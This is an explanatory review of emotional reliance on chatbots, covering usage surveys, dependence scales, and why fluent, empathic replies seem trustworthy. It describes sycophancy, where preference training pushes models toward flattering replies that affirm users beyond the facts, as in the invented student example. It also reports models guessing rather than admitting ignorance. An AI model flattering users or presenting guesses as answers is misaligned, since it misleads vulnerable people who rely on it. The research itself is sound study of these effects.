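# Emotional reliance on chatbots when lonely or tired, and why fluent, caring language seems trustworthy

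## What emotional reliance on a chatbot is and how common it is

Emotional reliance on a chatbot, such as ChatGPT or the companion app Replika, means regularly depending on it for comfort or emotional stability, to the point that being without it is distressing or it replaces other support. The research is recent. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use in general, the oldest from 2023.

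In an invented but ordinary case, a student is awake at two in the morning. A friend has not answered her last three messages, and her flatmates are asleep. She tells a chatbot about the silence and asks whether the friend has dropped her. Within seconds it replies with a few fluent paragraphs. It tells her that waiting for a reply hurts and that it makes sense that she keeps going over it. It adds that she has clearly put a lot into this friendship, and that people who value someone usually find a minute to write back. She feels calmer, but she also now half believes that the friendship is over, even though the chatbot had no information about the friend beyond what she typed.

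The calm she feels is comfort, which is real whether or not the chatbot's answer was right. Trust is her willingness to rely on the chatbot, for instance by accepting its reading of the silence. Trustworthiness is whether the chatbot deserves that trust on the matter at hand, and it can hardly deserve much when judging the motives of a stranger. If she then decides not to ring the friend because of the answer, she has relied on it. Emotional reliance requires repetition, along with distress when the chatbot is unavailable or a drift away from other support, so one such night doesn't qualify. Displacement means spending time with a chatbot, or confiding in it, in place of other people. "Dependence" is a stronger word. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reserves it for people who have lost some control over their use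 or whose use is harming them.

Psychologists measure how far someone follows advice with the "weight of advice", which is the change in the person's estimate after hearing the advice, divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If the student first put the chance that the friendship was over at 40%, the chatbot's answer implied 80%, and she ended at 60%, her weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the answer, and 1 that she adopted it completely.

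Several features of the reply could have moved her. One is processing fluency, which is how easy a message feels to take in, whatever its content. The reply was easy to read. It was also attuned, reflecting her feelings, words and situation back to her. Another feature is warmth, the degree to which a speaker's language leads others to infer good intentions. A further one is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. Social sycophancy is approving too readily of the user's actions or self-image. The reply did this in a small way when it told her, based only on her account, that she had clearly put a lot into the friendship.

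Her own state matters too. Loneliness is the painful sense that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. Social isolation means being alone, and a person can be lonely without being isolated, as she may be with flatmates in the next room. Fatigue means being less able or willing to make a mental effort, after lost sleep (sleepiness) or long work (mental fatigue).

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which developers train on an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. It generates each reply a fragment of a word at a time, using probabilities that depend on the conversation so far. *Tool or Companion?*, an article on psychological harm from chatbots, calls the caring tone that can result "simulated empathy". Developers usually train the model further on people's judgements. Raters choose between two replies to the same message, a second program learns to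 predict their choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well with that program. A rater reading about the silent friend cannot check what the friend thinks, and may well pick the kinder, more affirming reply. Over many thousands of choices, a model can drift towards pleasing answers even if nobody asked for flattery.

### How many people turn to chatbots for support

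*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. One in ten adults, or roughly one chatbot user in five, used them for emotional support or advice. For comparison, 4% used them for companionship and 42% to search for information (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support, twice the rate for all adults (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Pew also found that 12% of American teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation (Silberling, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, 2026).

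Other surveys have found much higher numbers. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots, and a third of those people considered the chatbot a friend. About 9% of adult internet users therefore had a chatbot friend, more than double Pew's figure for companionship. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Elon's description of these users includes people who get advice on important life issues or rehearse romantic or other situations through role-play, and someone might do either without thinking of it as emotional support. The polling company YouGov interviewed 4,000 adults in May for the project and drew a sample of 1,000 regular users, according to Kim (2026) in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people").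 Half of those who used chatbots this way said the conversations made them feel better when they were stressed or angry.

In the newest international figures, from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most companion users must have had one. Kim reports that a recruitment service in South Korea asked 1,110 young jobseekers where they turn first with a worry. Generative AI came second at 26%, behind friends at 31% and ahead of family at 18%. Because the poll covered only young jobseekers, its results cannot represent the whole country.

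All of these figures count anyone who has used a chatbot for emotional support, whether they asked it about a break-up once or cannot get to sleep without it. The best-known figure for heavier attachment comes from OpenAI's own *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The newsletter Platformer applied the 0.15% share to more than 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. OpenAI's estimate describes October 2025, and the company warned that later figures might not be comparable because its methods would change.

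The 0.15% and 10% figures are compatible because they measure different things. Pew asked people whether they ever do something. OpenAI searched conversations for signs of trouble, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and counted the people who showed such signs in a single week. That count may well miss a user who relies on ChatGPT every night but never writes anything that reveals it.

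Rare events are also hard to count. OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that belong in the category, and recall, the share of true cases that the system finds. As a made-up example, suppose that 150 out of 100,000 users show heightened attachment, and that an automated classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It will flag 135 true cases and 499 false ones, so its precision is only 21% despite its 90% recall. A raw count of flags would put the rate at 0.63%, about four times the true rate. A much stricter classifier could undercount instead, if it missed more true cases than it flagged false ones. OpenAI gave no margin of error for its 0.15% estimate.

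Conversation logs can also give the higher figure. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which 92.9% of students displayed companionship-style behaviour in their logs, while only 11.8% acknowledged using AI for companionship. The students may have underestimated how personal their conversations had become, or the researchers' category may have been broad enough to include ordinary friendliness. Either way, where the analyst sets the threshold matters at least as much as whether the evidence comes from logs or questionnaires. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have also combined the two kinds of evidence, matching users' survey answers to features of their conversations.

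### How researchers measure dependence

Most studies of dependence use questionnaires in which people rate how far they agree with a series of statements. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, gave items from several existing scales to 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week. They also asked participants directly whether they felt dependent, and asked them to describe dependence in their own words. Seventy-four said they felt dependent. The two groups' median answers to some of the items, where 1 is the strongest disagreement, were as follows.

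| Item | Range | Felt dependent (74) | Did not (216) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" | 1–4 | 3 | 1 |
| "I rely too much on AI chatbots" | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" | 1–5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" | 1–5 | 1 | 1 |

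People who called themselves dependent on a chatbot mostly disagreed with the statements on scales meant to detect dependence. Milton and colleagues conclude that these scales, which borrow heavily from clinical work on addiction, miss what dependence on a chatbot is like. Their participants described using chatbots constantly for every kind of task, feeling driven to save time, and handing over learning, decisions and feelings to the chatbot. Many also felt their own abilities weakening.

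The result could also mean that the emotional items measured emotional dependence correctly, and that the problem is using "dependent" for two different conditions. Someone who needs a chatbot to pass a maths class can truthfully report being dependent on it without being emotionally dependent. Only five of the 74 reported companionship-related reasons for using chatbots, and the questionnaire encouraged a broad reading of the word by pointing out that people are "dependent" on glasses to see. The items in the table also correlated positively with self-rated dependence (0.39 to 0.50), so they ranked people in roughly the right order even where the typical score was low.

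Some participants did describe emotional reliance in their written answers. One felt that they "have to talk to a chatbot to feel better" when they had a big emotion such as anxiety. Another used chatbots for support when no humans were available, and a third participant had come to turn to them over people they knew. Of 15 design features, only the chatbot's validation of the user's thoughts and feelings had an effect that clearly differed between the two groups. The dependent group said it had somewhat increased their use.

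The dependent group also used chatbots more often, typically several times a day compared with several times a week for the other group, but their sessions were not longer. Frequency alone is still a weak guide to dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people who use chatbots the same amount may do so for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance or as a central way of managing their emotions.

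Some newer scales measure the bond directly. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. It separately measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. Someone who finds a chatbot comforting but still has a circle of friends could score high on the first and low on the second. Few scales make this distinction, and a high score on one scale doesn't reliably predict a high score on another. Dagnino and colleagues found a study that named "reliance" as its subject but dealt with emotional bonding.

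### Whether "attachment" and "addiction" are the right words

Psychologists first developed attachment theory to describe infants and their caregivers, and later extended it to adult relationships. An attachment figure is a safe haven, someone to go to in distress, and a secure base from which to face the world. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) cites research in which people seek closeness to a chatbot and use it as a safe haven. The paper's own analysis covered 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, three-quarters of whom named a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT as their companion. They ranged from treating the AI as a tool to feeling intimately bonded with it, and users could feel deep companionship without believing that the AI had a mind.

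It is hard to deny that something like attachment occurs. Whether it is attachment in the full sense is more doubtful, since seeking comfort is only one part of what attachment theory describes, and a chatbot owes its user nothing and gives up nothing for her. The word doesn't imply illness, and Yan warns against treating every attachment as pathological when some may be supportive.

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue from 334 Reddit posts that reliance on chatbots can amount to addiction. They propose three types: escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship, and "epistemic rabbit holes", or endless rounds of question and answer. According to Neuroscience News, they checked the posts against six standard components of behavioural addiction, including conflict with work or relationships and relapse after attempts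 to quit. Some teenagers have reported similar problems, including lost sleep, trouble at school and strained relationships, according to Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*.

These accounts are good evidence that some people struggle to stop, but they can't show how many do, because people who write about being hooked on a chatbot are self-selected. Shen and colleagues themselves note that chatbot addiction is not a clinical diagnosis, as The Brighter Side of News' *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more* reports. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues went further in 2025, arguing that people are not becoming "AIholic", and Milton and colleagues cite them on the danger of treating ordinary behaviour as a disorder. Yan similarly argues that new or intensive use is not an illness until someone demonstrates impairment.

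Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret users' distress when a chatbot changes or disappears. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported grief, anger and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens these reactions to withdrawal, but notes that they may not be clinically diagnosable. People also grieve when a friend moves away, though, and that grief is not usually called withdrawal. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review of such cases, concludes that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companion AI as a clinical disorder.

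Of the 22 first-hand empirical studies of relationships and outcomes in Yan's corpus, 16 offered weak grounds for causal claims, six offered moderate grounds and none offered strong ones. Yan selected and graded the studies alone, so the exact counts deserve some caution. Most of the evidence comes from surveys taken at a single moment, which cannot show whether people lose control over time. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes a more direct test of whether difficulty adapting to the loss of a particular AI companion predicts lasting distress or disruption of daily life, beyond the effects of general dependence on AI and the ordinary pain of losing something one was fond of.

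## Why language that is easy to read can seem true

The student could not check what her friend was thinking, so she judged the chatbot's answer partly by how easily it read. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe a statement when it is easy to process, even if the ease has nothing to do with whether it is true. Most of their experiments used trivia, advertising claims or news headlines, so applying the results to chatbots is an inference. A few recent experiments have tested related features of chatbot answers directly.

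### From ease to belief

Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, explains how a message that is easy to take in can come to seem true. Psychologists call this ease perceptual fluency when its cause is physical, such as a clear font or a familiar accent. Conceptual fluency comes from the meaning, for instance when the wording is simple or the reader already knows something about the subject. Most text on a screen is legible, so the fluency of chatbot replies probably comes mainly from their meaning. The reply the student received was grammatical and orderly, and it used details she had typed seconds earlier.

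The reader then feels this ease, which is mildly pleasant. Researchers have detected the pleasure in people's reports of their mood and in the activity of the muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile. But people often can't tell from the feeling what made a text easy or hard to read. It may be hard to follow because its argument makes no sense, the light is poor or the reader is tired. People therefore tend to attribute the feeling to whatever they are thinking about at the time. In an experiment by Song and Schwarz, people who read the instructions for an exercise routine in a hard-to-read font expected the exercises to be difficult. When people realise that the font is the problem, it stops affecting their judgement.

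In the last step, people judge whether a claim is true. According to Schwarz, they ask some of five questions: whether the claim fits what they already know, whether it is coherent, whether there is evidence for it, whether other people believe it and whether its source is credible. They can work out the answers, which takes time and effort, or they can go by how easy the claim is to read. Easy reading makes them more likely to answer yes to each question.

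When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Song and Schwarz put this question to participants after warning them that some questions might be faulty and asking them to write "can't say" if so. When the question was in a clear black font, 88% of participants missed the error, compared with 52% when it was in a grey, script-like font. Participants were much less likely to use what they knew about the story when the question was easy to read.

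Ease can also make an opinion seem popular. Weaver and colleagues showed participants a video of a group discussion and asked how many people would share an opinion that came up in it. Participants estimated 57% after hearing the opinion once, 72% after hearing it from three different speakers, and 67% after hearing one speaker repeat it three times. A chatbot that repeats the same interpretation of a friend's silence in every reply might have a similar effect, but the speakers in this experiment were people on video.

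### The experiments on legibility and repetition

The cleanest way to test fluency is to change only how easy a statement is to read. Reber and Schwarz (1999) did this with colour in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background and asked whether each was true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some were in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Participants judged the clearly visible statements true more often than chance and the less visible ones true at chance level. The colour of the text is unrelated to where a city is, so the ease of reading must have made the difference.

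Repetition also makes a statement easier to process. In 1977, Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence that each of 60 statements was true, on three occasions two weeks apart. Some statements were correct, such as that lithium is the lightest metal, and others were false, such as that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947. Some appeared two or three times. The more often people had seen a statement, the more confident they were that it was true, whether or not it was. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Later studies found it with political beliefs and marketing claims, and with gaps of minutes to months between exposures.

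The repetition effect is larger than the colour effect. Psychologists often report the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues combined 70 studies of repetition and found an average d of 0.49. The colour experiment had a d of 0.13. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement roughly 64% of the time. For a d of 0.13, the figure would be 54%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

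Repetition may have a stronger effect because it makes a claim familiar as well as easier to read, and people may take that familiarity as a sign that they once learned the claim somewhere reliable. When Begg and colleagues first mentioned just a topic, such as the body temperature of a hen, people were later more willing to believe a specific figure for it. Repetition experiments therefore measure the effects of fluency and familiarity together, so the smaller number is the better guide to the effect of easy reading alone.

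Another reason to expect a modest effect from a chatbot's prose is that its replies are about equally fluent. Schwarz notes that people respond more to changes in fluency than to a constant level of it, so the effect is larger when the same person sees easy and difficult statements in turn. A regular user of a chatbot may stop noticing its fluency. The contrast might return when the user compares the chatbot with other sources, such as a friend's rambling voice message or a dense medical leaflet. Experiments in which each person rates a mixture of statements don't measure how large that contrast would be.

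Ease can also make opposite claims seem true. Newman and colleagues asked some people whether the singer Nick Cave was alive and others whether he was dead. Adding a photograph of him made both claims more believable, presumably because it made each easier to imagine. The student's chatbot could have written just as smoothly that friends go quiet when they are busy, and she might have found that convincing too.

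### Why people learn to trust ease

Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, argues that people judge easy-to-read statements to be true because they have learned that such statements tend to be true. If so, they should be able to learn the reverse, and he reversed the effect by teaching participants a different link between ease and truth. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* supports this explanation by finding that repetition could make information seem more fake as well as more true, which would be odd if ease simply made everything seem better.

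Ease of reading is a useful sign of truth only to the extent that true statements read fluently more often than false ones. In an invented example, half of 1,000 statements are true, and 80% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones read fluently.

| | Reads fluently | Reads awkwardly |
|---|---|---|
| True (500) | 400 | 100 |
| False (500) | 200 | 300 |
| Share that is true | 67% | 25% |

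Someone who knew nothing about the subject would be right to favour the fluent statements. Of the 600 that read fluently, 400 are true, which is 67%. In the notation of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the calculation is

P(true | fluent) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67.

Now suppose a machine writes all 1,000 statements, and 95% of the true ones and 95% of the false ones read fluently. That gives 475 fluent true statements and 475 fluent false ones, so a fluent statement is true only 50% of the time. A reader who still expects 67% will trust the machine too much, even though relying on fluency worked well for them before.

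The 50% comes from assuming that half the statements are true. If the machine were right 90% of the time, its fluent and awkward statements alike would be true 90% of the time. Fluency would still add no information, so the reader would need to know how often the machine is right on that kind of question. The example also assumes that fluency is better evidence of truth in human writing, for instance because people who don't know a subject tend to write about it vaguely or clumsily. That is plausible for an exam answer, but less so for something written by a practised liar.

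*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* also uses Bayes' theorem and concludes that fluency is a reliable sign of truth if most of the statements a person has come across are true. Statements are easier to process when a person has seen or heard them before, so in that case the statements that feel easy will mostly be true. This supports trusting fluency only for claims the reader has already come across in some form, so it gives little reason to trust a new claim about a particular friend because it is easy to read.

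Direct evidence on whether true statements feel easier to read is mixed. *Truth feels easy* reports five experiments with 712 people in total. Participants found statements they knew to be true easier to read than ones they knew to be false, and correct sums easier than incorrect ones. When they did not know whether a statement was true, the true ones were no easier to read. So ease seems to follow what people already believe. People could still have learned to associate ease with truth from facts they knew, then applied that association to other claims, which would explain why they rely on ease. But they would then be relying on it most when they don't know whether a claim is true, which is when ease is least informative.

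### Where the effect weakens or disappears

*Truthiness, the illusory truth effect, and the role of need for cognition* reproduced, across five experiments, earlier findings that statements seem truer when they are repeated or shown with uninformative photographs. The photograph effect is called "truthiness", and people who enjoy thinking hard were little or no better at resisting it. Some evidence suggested that repetition affected them more if they had not been warned, possibly because thinking a statement over makes it easier to process later.

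Checking statements for accuracy when first reading them can keep repetition from making them seem truer. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 527 people read 60 statements about products with made-up brand names. After about a minute of arithmetic, they rated 120 statements, half of which were new, and gave the repeated ones higher truth ratings. In the second, participants had to judge whether each statement was true when they first read it, and repeated and new statements then seemed equally true.

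In Bell's study, 20% of the statements carried an advertising label for some participants and 60% did for others, but this made no difference to the repetition effect. Unkelbach's participants learned a new meaning for fluency when an experimenter taught it to them, but Bell's participants did not adjust by themselves to a less trustworthy mix of sources. Chatbot users may be slow to adjust too, particularly on personal questions, where they seldom find out whether the answer was right. Someone who opens a chatbot for comfort is probably reading more like the participants in the first experiment than those in the second. Neither experiment tested legibility, though, so an accuracy check might not remove the smaller effect of easy reading.

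A different kind of ease had no reliable effect in two recent experiments. *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026) tested whether people believe a headline more when reasons to believe it come to mind easily. In the first experiment, 128 participants saw six ambiguous headlines, three real and three fake, and wrote either two or six reasons why each might be true, or why it might be false. Writing six reasons felt harder, which should have made those reasons less persuasive, but it did not reliably change how credible people found the headlines. The second experiment, with 135 participants, gave some of them a 20-second limit and had the same result.

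These null results concern how easily people can think of reasons, not how easily they can read a sentence. The manipulation may also have been too weak. Even participants who had to think of only two reasons gave the task a median difficulty of 6.83 out of 9, compared with 8.00 for those who had to think of six, so hardly anyone found it easy. Credibility ratings did depend on which side people had to argue, averaging 4.92 out of 9 among those who wrote reasons for a headline and 3.65 among those who wrote reasons against it. More familiar headlines also seemed more credible, with a correlation of about 0.40.

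In *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026), American adults watched an educational video about viruses. For some of them, the researchers laid a faint, slightly mistimed copy of the picture over the original, without changing the presenter's words. This made the video harder to process and less credible in two experiments, with 333 and 355 people. In a third, with 365 people, the researchers replaced the presenter's face or voice with a deepfake, a computer-generated imitation. The deepfakes also lowered credibility, but viewers did not rate them as harder to process. People can evidently lose trust in something because it looks wrong, even when it is easy to follow. Smooth chatbot prose could therefore gain trust partly because it lacks the spelling mistakes and odd phrasing that make readers suspicious, whether or not it feels easy to read.

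### Explanations, length and confident wording

Chatbots usually add a paragraph supporting their answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affect readers. They asked 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from a fictional model named Theta and then gave their own. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it explained its answer and whether it included links to sources. ChatGPT had written the explanations in advance, for both right and wrong answers.

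| Theta's answer | Agreed, no explanation | Agreed, with explanation | Rated justification, with explanation (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 5.52 |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.51 |

These figures are for answers without links. An explanation raised agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation, probably because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer was often more tempting. Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, 65.3% wanted to ask one after an answer with no explanation, compared with 27.6% after an answer with an explanation.

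The ratings in the last column are close to a real case of the invented example. The same machine argued for both right and wrong answers, and people rated its justifications equally good. The quality of an argument might have helped participants identify right answers if only those answers had come with good arguments, but here it was almost no help.

Kim and colleagues did not manipulate fluency, however. Theta's bare answers were single, readable sentences. The explained ones were up to 180 words long and, if anything, took more effort to read. Participants presumably responded to the supporting detail, or to the impression that Theta could back up its answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who don't engage closely with an explanation may go by its fluency or by superficial signs of expertise, but their experiment could not test this.

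Participants did better when they had something to check. Without an explanation, links to sources lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%, even though people clicked on a link only about 28% of the time. With both an explanation and links, agreement with wrong answers went back up to 76.9%. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One from Theta included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that come to about half.

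The experiment also can't separate detail from length, because the explained answers were both longer and more detailed. To test length alone, researchers would have to add words that give no further support. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favour longer and more detailed explanations. They think chatbots likely explain themselves by default because raters' choices in training passed on this preference. Long answers may also discourage checking. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that the speed and volume of chatbot text make it hard to verify and lead users to mistake fluency or length for accuracy.

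Research on confident wording usually tests the effect of adding doubt, for example by putting phrases that express uncertainty into chatbot answers or highlighting the parts most likely to be wrong. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, some of these methods helped people rely on the answers more appropriately and others did not. Hedges help only if they appear where the model is more likely to be wrong. A well-calibrated model that gave its confidence as 70% would be right 70% of the time, but Liu and colleagues note that models are often poorly calibrated. If a model hedges true and false answers equally, neither its hedges nor its fluency can help readers tell which answers are true.

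Liu and colleagues also studied how people behave while using a chatbot. They gave 77 people from two universities a quiz, an article to summarise and a trip to plan, along with a chatbot whose answers contained plausible errors that the researchers had inserted. They logged clicks, scrolling and copying, and checked whether the errors ended up in people's final work. Those who avoided the errors tended to read the task carefully first and to edit what they pasted. Those who fell for them copied large sections and kept returning to the chatbot's answers. Some of them hesitated and asked a follow-up question, then accepted the error. The researchers did not vary anyone's habits, so this is only a correlation, and participants had instructions to use the chatbot. Still, it suggests that doubting an answer may not protect people from an error if they rely on the same chatbot to resolve the doubt.

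### How often chatbots guess

A convincing explanation does the most harm when the answer it supports is a guess. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Ordinary grading gives a wrong answer the same score as a blank, so a model can only gain by guessing, and developers have a reason to train models that always attempt an answer. AA-Omniscience deducts points for wrong answers. It also produces a "hallucination rate". Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share on which it guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

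The rates for leading models in autumn 2026 varied widely. The table combines late-October results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) with mid-November results from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting.

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
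| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

A hallucination rate of 59% means that a model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, on 59% of the questions it did not get right. The share of its answers that are wrong therefore also depends on how many questions it gets right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave both figures for two models in September, using an earlier version of the test whose results are not comparable with those in the table. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51%, so out of 100 questions it would get 63 right, get about 19 wrong and decline about 18. Argon answered 50% correctly and had a rate of 15%, so it would get 50 right, get 7 or 8 wrong and decline about 42. GPT-6 Astra got more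 questions right overall, but when it gave an answer, it was right about 77% of the time, compared with about 87% for Argon.

Guessing has become less common in some newer models, but progress has been uneven. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the earlier version of the test. On the updated version, the rate then rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Users can't easily notice such a change, because a guess can read as well as a correct answer.

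The test questions are also difficult and have known answers. Most everyday questions are easier, so wrong answers should be rarer in ordinary use than in these tests. No model could have had the information to answer the student's question, and a low hallucination rate on factual questions does not guarantee that a model's reply will acknowledge this kind of gap when someone asks it to assess a friendship.

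## Why language that fits one's feelings can seem trustworthy

Fluency makes a message easier to believe. People also judge the sender, and they are more inclined to listen to someone who seems to understand them and wish them well. The student's chatbot described her situation back to her accurately and kindly. If a flatmate had done that at two in the morning, she would have had good reason to think the flatmate cared about her.

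### How a reply signals care

Psychologists use "perceived responsiveness" to mean the sense that someone understands you, validates your feelings and cares about you. Attention alone doesn't usually produce it. In *Feeling Heard*, a study of listening at work, people said they typically felt heard only when an attentive listener also made a reasonable attempt to meet their needs, which could mean giving advice on the spot or following up over a long period. One participant, Jessica, described a listener who came back to her every week.

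Suppose the student writes to the chatbot again the next night: "She's read my message and still hasn't answered. I feel stupid for checking my phone." It might reply: "That sounds really hurtful. You're not stupid for checking your phone. What did you two last talk about?"

The first sentence names a feeling that she had not named. If a person had written it, it would suggest that they had thought about what the silence was like for her. The second sentence repeats her own words, which would show that they had listened, and treats her reaction as reasonable. The question would suggest that they want to hear more. Writing such a reply takes a person some attention, so it is decent evidence that they care. A language model can produce the same reply from the two sentences she typed, and can do this for any user at any hour. Only the question could improve the advice, because her answer might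 contain something relevant, although it would still be her side of the story.

To be worth trusting, an adviser needs competence as well as caring intentions. According to the Stereotype Content Model (Fiske and colleagues, 2002), people's stereotypes of social groups vary along two dimensions, warmth and competence. Competence is the ability to carry out one's intentions. A kind neighbour who knows nothing about medicine is warm but not a competent medical adviser. Researchers have since applied the model to computers. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites earlier work in which warmth influenced trust in AI more strongly than competence did. If that is right, a chatbot could gain a good deal of trust by seeming kind, regardless of how much it knows.

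### Comparing empathy from chatbots and people

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a difficult situation they were dealing with. Each person then received a reply written by either Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, or an untrained person. The researchers separately varied whether they told the recipient that an AI or a human had written the reply, so they could measure the effect of the words apart from the effect of believing that a machine wrote them.

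People felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but less heard when they believed an AI had written it. Wakslak explains in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the two effects were of similar size and essentially cancelled out. The AI's replies focused on emotional support and avoided offering too many practical suggestions. Yin thinks people often want to validate someone who is complaining but don't know how.

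Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared AI with more skilled human responders. They wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from GPT-4 and from people. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from the best five of ten writers, as ranked by students and research assistants. In the other two, they came from volunteers at a Canadian crisis line. Across the four experiments, 556 participants read pairs of replies, one from GPT-4 and one from a person, and rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5.

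| Human writers | Did raters know which reply was AI? | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected writers | No | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| Selected writers | Half did | 4.06 | 3.60 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | Half did | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | Yes | 3.91 | 3.41 |

Knowing the source cut the AI's lead by more than half, from 0.65 to 0.27 points in the second experiment and from 0.83 to 0.38 in the third. The lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. In the last experiment, participants also rated the three parts of responsiveness, and the AI's replies scored higher on all of them, by 0.24 points for understanding, 0.30 for validation and 0.55 for caring. The lead was therefore largest on the quality people might least expect a machine to have.

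However, the raters were reading replies to someone else's troubles. The crisis-line volunteers had also trained for phone calls, where tone of voice and well-timed silences help, so their written replies may not reflect their full skill.

In nine studies reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 people described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply written by an AI. The researchers told some of them that a human had written it. Although the wording was held constant, these participants found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading it. The benefit shrank if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI. The label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. People seem fairly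 willing to accept that a machine has understood them, but much less willing to believe it feels for them.

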